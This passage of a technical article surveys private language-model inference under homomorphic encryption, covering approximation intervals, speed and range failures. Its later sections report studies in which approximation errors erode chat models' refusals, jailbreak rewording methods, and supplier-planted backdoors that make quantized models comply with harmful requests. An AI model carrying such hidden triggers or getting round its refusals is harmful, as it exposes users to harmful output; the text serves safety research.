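| Exponential in softmax | 17 | 9 |
| Inverse square roots in softmax, all rounds | 218 | 218 |

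The RMSNorm degrees are about ten times what the narrow interval of Park and colleagues would need. By the Legendre formula, degree 251 is enough for an interval whose upper end is roughly 3,700 times its lower end, compared with 30 times in the prefixed model. The comparison is rough because Fan and colleagues limit the absolute error, while the formula limits the relative error. But it is consistent with a model whose first token still has massive activations inside the encrypted prompt.

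Evaluating these high-degree polynomials takes little time compared with the 11.1 seconds for a whole layer, about half of which goes to matrix operations. RMSNorm needs one inverse square root per token, or 128 for a layer with 128 tokens, and evaluating its polynomial takes about 0.01 seconds. SiLU has 14,336 inputs per token, or 1.8 million in all, and its polynomial takes 0.36 seconds at degree 64 and 0.15 seconds at degree 23.

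A wide RMSNorm interval increases computation mainly by requiring more sequential multiplications, which affect how often the server must bootstrap. Lowering the polynomial degree helps only if it removes a bootstrapping step, and Fan and colleagues note that for RMSNorm it does not necessarily do so.

Softmax scores vary between layers too. Themis uses two squaring rounds in most layers, three in layers 2 and 14, four in layers 0 and 1, and five in the last layer, 31. With 128 tokens, two rounds cover scores down to about −19, and five rounds cover scores down to about −155. The extra rounds require extra bootstrapping.

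The full computation takes 366.4 seconds on one Nvidia H100 and uses up to 58.9 GiB of its memory. An earlier way of arranging the data in ciphertexts took 1,651.9 seconds for the same model and input. Fan and colleagues compared the two layer by layer using the same polynomials, so the speedup comes from the data arrangement, not from narrower ranges.

It is not yet known whether the encrypted model predicts text as well as the original. The September 2026 preprint has the placeholder "XXX" where the encrypted perplexity should be, and the perplexity of 12.79 given earlier comes from running the polynomials unencrypted. Three encrypted runs on one 128-token prompt all produced the expected next token. This rules out gross failure on that input, but a token that the model strongly prefers can remain its top prediction despite fairly large errors.

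### Speed compared with ordinary inference

In *SoK: Private LLM Inference using Approximate Homomorphic Encryption*, Al Badawi, Alexandru and colleagues (2026) reviewed 20 systems that run language models under CKKS. They found that encrypted inference is about 10,000 times slower than ordinary inference. They concluded that it is feasible for models with up to 8 billion parameters but "operationally impractical" for many uses where a person waits for the answer.

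Al Badawi and colleagues found that only 20% of the implementations they surveyed run a standard model without retraining or replacing parts of it while keeping the whole prompt encrypted. Park and colleagues' 4,096-token setting does not qualify because it encrypts only the final 128 tokens. Al Badawi and colleagues also report that polynomial approximations of unmodified models keep accuracy high, from BERT-Tiny, a very small text classifier, to Llama-3-8B.

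The total delay grows in proportion to the length of the reply. At 33 seconds per token, a 200-token reply takes almost two hours. At the 1 second per token given in the talk, it takes a little over three minutes but still occupies eight graphics cards. The 366 seconds for Themis cover one pass over the prompt, which produces a single new token.

MPC is also limited by the connection between the parties. Zhao and Fang used a 10 GB-per-second link. SOAL exchanges 261 GB per token for Llama-2-7B, which would take about 35 minutes to send at 1 gigabit per second. *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of security for hosted models, reports that PUMA takes about five minutes per token for a 7-billion-parameter model and that most tests of private inference use models no larger than about the size of BERT.

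### If an outlier still reaches a narrow interval

A low-degree polynomial on a narrow interval stays accurate for inputs very slightly beyond the interval. An input 1% above the end of the interval from 0.18 to 5.5 gives an error of less than 1% with the degree-22 series, whereas the degree-291 series for the wide interval fails completely at the same relative overshoot. But an outlier that the wide interval would have covered is now far outside the narrow one. Suppose a token in the user's text developed a mean square of 1,230 despite the prefix, in a layer where a typical mean square of 0.25 is scaled to 1. The degree-22 series would return a number near $10^{74}$, while the wide-interval series would have returned the correct 0.0285.

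SOAL's shorter iteration has an even tighter limit. For a scaled input $x$, its starting guess is

$$0.913 - 0.860u + 1.029u^2 - 0.359u^3, \qquad u = x - 1.$$

In exact arithmetic, two Newton-Raphson steps bring this to within about 1% of the right answer for inputs from 0.1 to 3. The cubic turns negative at about 3.3, and the iteration then settles on the wrong sign or diverges:

| Scaled input | Right answer | Result after two steps |
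|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.577 | 0.571 |
| 3.5 | 0.53 | −0.53 |
| 4 | 0.5 | about −7,500 |

If the typical input is 1, an input of 4 comes from a token whose vector is only twice as long as usual. The eleven-step baseline would handle that token correctly, because it covers a range about 100 times as wide. SOAL's perplexities suggest that such tokens are rare in encyclopedia articles and web pages, if the tests used the approximated functions.

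A CKKS server cannot check for out-of-range inputs, so the user may notice a failure only after decryption, if the reply is nonsense. A moderate overshoot can be harder to spot than an enormous one. For example, it could give an inverse square root the wrong sign, which would not make later layers overflow.

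## Safety and security tests of approximated models

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, but perplexity does not measure whether an approximated model still refuses them. In *Activation Approximations Can Incur Safety Vulnerabilities Even in Aligned LLMs*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested ten open chat models and found that small approximation errors can severely weaken these refusals.

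### Harmful answers under three kinds of approximation

Zhang and colleagues studied three ways to save computation:

- Polynomials replace the activation function and the normalization, as in private inference.
- Sparsification sets activations near zero to exactly zero, so that the hardware can skip the weights that would multiply them.
- Quantization rounds activations to 8 or 4 bits. They kept the weights at 16 bits to isolate the effect of the activations.

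Each model received 520 harmful requests from a public collection, and a classifier judged whether the answers were harmful. The table gives some of the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, along with perplexity on WikiText-2.

| Approximation | Harmful answers | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.19% | 8.05 |
| Polynomials from BumbleBee | 20.56% | 11.28 |
| Polynomials from BOLT | 35.76% | 15.81 |
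| Polynomials from Iron | 58.07% | 43.74 |
| Sparsification, 10% zeros | 5.00% | 8.05 |
| Sparsification, 25% zeros | 28.85% | 8.09 |
| Sparsification, 90% zeros | 0.02% | 206.47 |
| SmoothQuant, 8 bits | 41.92% | 9.56 |

The exact model gave 1 harmful answer in 520. Setting 10% of activations to zero raised the number to 26 but left perplexity unchanged to two decimal places, so unchanged perplexity is not evidence that a model still refuses harmful requests. The quality figures for the encrypted Llama systems are perplexities and question-answering scores, so they don't show whether those systems still refuse such requests either.

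The model's general ability fell in the polynomial rows, where perplexity rose by at least 40%. Zhang and colleagues express the errors of these systems as equivalent random noise, so these rows probably do not come from encrypted runs. When 90% of the values were zero, the model wrote nonsense, which the classifier counts as harmless.

They then added random noise of increasing strength to the feed-forward blocks of all ten models and recorded the strength at which harmful answers peaked, so the results are worst cases among the strengths tested. The table shows five models, with noise added to the normalized input of each block.

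| Model | Harmful, exact | Harmful, with noise | Perplexity, exact | Perplexity, with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 1.34% | 56.73% | 7.84 | 7.91 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 0.00% | 37.48% | 5.74 | 5.81 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 34.61% | 73.18% | 6.13 | 6.40 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.19% | 69.23% | 8.05 | 14.79 |
| Phi-3-Mini-4K-Instruct | 0.00% | 82.61% | 6.71 | 24.79 |

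Zhang and colleagues conclude that models lose safety before they lose ability, and the first three rows fit that conclusion. The paper also cites Llama-3.1-8B as a case with almost no loss of ability, although the model's perplexity nearly doubled.

Errors in the first few layers caused most of the damage (the first four in the Llama and Phi models, the first seven in Mistral-7B). In the first layer of Llama-2-7B-Chat, the vectors of harmful requests normally form a cluster separate from those of harmless ones. Approximation scattered this cluster, lowering the average cosine similarity between harmful requests from 0.52 to 0.40, and many of their vectors moved among the harmless ones. The model may then fail to recognize a request as harmful. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on two-dimensional projections for two models.

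### Small errors versus range failure

The study shows the effect of small errors inside the working range. The errors Zhang and colleagues measured averaged zero and had a single peak. With 25% zeros, the values removed from a feed-forward block's input were at most 0.11 in magnitude. The simulated noise had the same shape as the measured errors and did not include the rare, enormous values that a polynomial returns outside its interval. A curve fitted to the bulk of the errors would also miss a few extreme ones, so these results might not show range failures in the polynomial systems even if they happened.

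Outliers can still contribute to in-range errors, because the quantization formula that Zhang and colleagues give ties the step size to the largest activation.

No published test appears to have measured refusals after an out-of-range input. A severe failure would probably garble the answer, and a test that counts only harmful answers would score the garbled answer as safe. A milder failure might weaken refusals much as noise does.

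### Safety training with added noise

Zhang and colleagues propose a defence called QuadA, which changes the training that teaches a model to refuse. This training usually uses direct preference optimization, which takes pairs of answers and raises the probability of the better one relative to the worse one. QuadA does this while adding each model's worst-case noise to its sensitive early layers. It also adds a loss term that favours similar first-layer vectors across the training prompts.

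After the same training without noise, the ten models still gave harmful answers to 36–81% of requests. With QuadA, the rate was at most 1.05%. But when the training noise was 10% stronger than the worst-case level, the rate was 22–62%. This is odd, because a model that tolerates strong noise should also tolerate weaker noise. The result suggests that the defence depends on a close match between the training noise and the later errors. However, Zhang and colleagues report that harmful answers from QuadA models stayed rare over the whole range of noise they tried.

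QuadA also made models more resistant to three automated methods that reword requests to get past refusals. The highest success rate against any QuadA model was 10.4%, compared with 98.5% against an original model. These tests seem to have run without approximation, because the original models' rates without rewording match those of the exact models.

The defence has practical limitations. The model's developer has to apply it, because companies that only deploy a model often lack the data and computing power for safety training. Adding noise to all layers raised perplexity without further improving safety. Zhang and colleagues measured perplexity after the training, but not whether the models refused harmless requests more often. Training with small noise also does not prepare a model for an error thousands of times larger.

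### Why range failures can go unnoticed

A CKKS server gets no error message when a value goes out of range, and decryption always returns some numbers. The client can tell from a nonsensical reply that something went wrong, but not in which layer. It has nothing to compare a fluent but wrong reply with, because the model is on the server.

Ordinary services can log extreme values and widen an approximation interval after a failure. The operator of an encrypted service has no such log, so the same kind of text can keep failing for different users until someone complains. Under MPC, the parties can check whether a value falls outside its interval, but opening the result reveals something about the private text.

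The available checks each leave a gap:

| Check | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration on unencrypted texts | Wrong intervals for ordinary text | Rare tokens and kinds of text absent from the sample |
| Safety margin, such as Fan and colleagues' factor of 1.2 | Slight overshoots | Outliers far above the sample maximum |
| Client checks the prompt before encrypting it | Malformed inputs | Valid text that produces large values in later layers |
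| Client checks the decrypted scores | Gross failures | Plausible wrong answers |

A mathematical error bound can cover every input, but only if its assumptions hold. *Precise Approximation of Convolutional Neural Networks for Homomorphically Encrypted Data* (2021) proves a bound on the error of a whole image network, assuming an interval $[-B, B]$ large enough to hold the inputs of every approximated function. For a language model with massive activations, the difficulty is whether any interval that large is still practical to compute with.

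In principle, the server could also return encrypted copies of the mean squares inside RMSNorm, which the client could decrypt and check against the intervals. For 128 tokens and the 65 normalization steps of Llama-2-7B, that is only 8,320 numbers. However, the client would then learn internal values of the model.

### Inputs that leave the range on purpose

No published test appears to show a user deliberately writing text that pushes a language model's values out of their approximation intervals. The closest result involving inputs is the search described earlier, which found small rotations and faint noise that made image classifiers overflow. Text is harder to search because it consists of whole tokens, while every pixel of an image can be changed slightly.

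A user who did this to an encrypted prompt would mostly spoil their own reply. The risk is greater when the prompt includes someone else's text, such as a web page to summarize, because the page's author could try to make the summary fail.

*ReQOR* (Seo, Park and Park, 2026) studies models that behave normally at full precision and misbehave after quantization. In one type of attack, the model's supplier plants outliers among the weights so that other weights round to zero. Existing defences largely failed against this attack.

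ReQOR runs the exact and rounded versions of each matrix multiplication on the same input and finds the main directions in which their outputs differ. It then restores the exact result along those directions. This greatly reduced the success of the outlier attack, and a compact version needed only about 3.2% more memory.

Other attacks in the study do not rely on planted outliers. In these attacks, three manipulated versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct complied with 0–15% of harmful requests at full precision and 82–88% after quantization. Testing only the exact model can therefore be misleading. Seo and colleagues tested only quantization, so it is unknown whether a supplier could also hide behaviour that appears when a model is approximated with polynomials or lookup tables.

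### Whether a wrong range estimate weakens the encryption

A range failure does not by itself help a server that sees only ciphertexts, because CKKS relies on a mathematical problem that is equally hard whatever the encrypted values are. The risk arises when someone other than the key holder learns the decrypted result.

In simplified form, a CKKS ciphertext is a pair $(a, b)$ with

$$b = a\cdot s + m + e,$$

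where $s$ is the secret key, $m$ is the message and $e$ is a small random error. Decryption returns $m + e$. Li and Micciancio pointed out in 2021 that anyone who knows $m$ and sees the decrypted result can work out $e$, which leaves a linear equation for the key.

The standard remedy is to add random noise to the decrypted result before sharing it. *Application-Aware Approximate Homomorphic Encryption* (Alexandru, Al Badawi and colleagues, 2024) gives the noise's standard deviation as $\sqrt{12}\cdot 2^{s_0/2}\,t$, where $t$ is the estimated error of the computation and $s_0$ is the security level in bits. If the true error is $k$ times the estimate, only $s_0 - 2\log_2 k$ bits of security remain. With $s_0 = 60$, an error 1,000 times the estimate leaves about 40 bits, and an error a billion times the estimate leaves almost none.

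Out-of-range inputs could cause errors that leak information when the decrypted output is shared. Outside its approximation interval, a polynomial can be steep enough to greatly magnify small errors in its input, and a value too large for the ciphertext wraps around. A range estimate that is too narrow can therefore undermine the security guarantee as well as the answer. This follows from the formula, and no published attack appears to have used it against a language model. A client who keeps the reply private avoids this leak, and publishing only the chosen words, without the raw scores, should hide most of the error.

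Alexandru and colleagues argue that a CKKS set-up should guarantee correctness and security only for a declared set of computations and inputs. They note that the server cannot check whether encrypted inputs belong to that set, so inputs must be checked before encryption. This check does little to protect a language model, because a text that triggers an outlier is still a valid text. They also recommend estimating errors on representative inputs, which has the same weakness as calibration. According to *Fully Homomorphic Encryption for Statistical Modeling* (2026), version 1.5.1 of OpenFHE, a widely used library, does not include their checking framework.

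Checking the output can itself leak information. Bian, Choe and colleagues (2026), in *Reaction Attack on CKKS Deployments with Asymptotically Optimal Query Complexity*, considered a dishonest server that sends manipulated results and watches whether the client accepts them or asks for a retry. They recovered the full secret key from these reactions alone in every setting they tested, using between about 340 and 109,000 reactions depending on the type and size of the key. The attack does not break the underlying encryption or need a genuine range failure. But if genuine failures are common, clients will get used to retrying and have less reason to suspect the server.

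Alexandru and colleagues treat a failed error check as a critical fault in the set-up. They say a single check reveals at most one bit, which is harmless on its own, but Bian and colleagues show that revealing thousands of chosen bits is harmful. A client that automatically resends a prompt whenever the reply looks wrong therefore takes a risk, even though checking the reply is its main way to detect a range failure.

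### The age of the tested models

Most of these tests used older open models. The ten models that Zhang and colleagues tested date from 2023 and 2024. They could not test closed models because their providers do not let outsiders alter the activations. Encrypted tests are even further behind current models. POLARIS, the reference system that Al Badawi and colleagues released with their survey, so far runs only BERT-Tiny and BERT-Mini.

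The rates of harmful answers may not hold for newer models, which can differ in safety training and outlier size.
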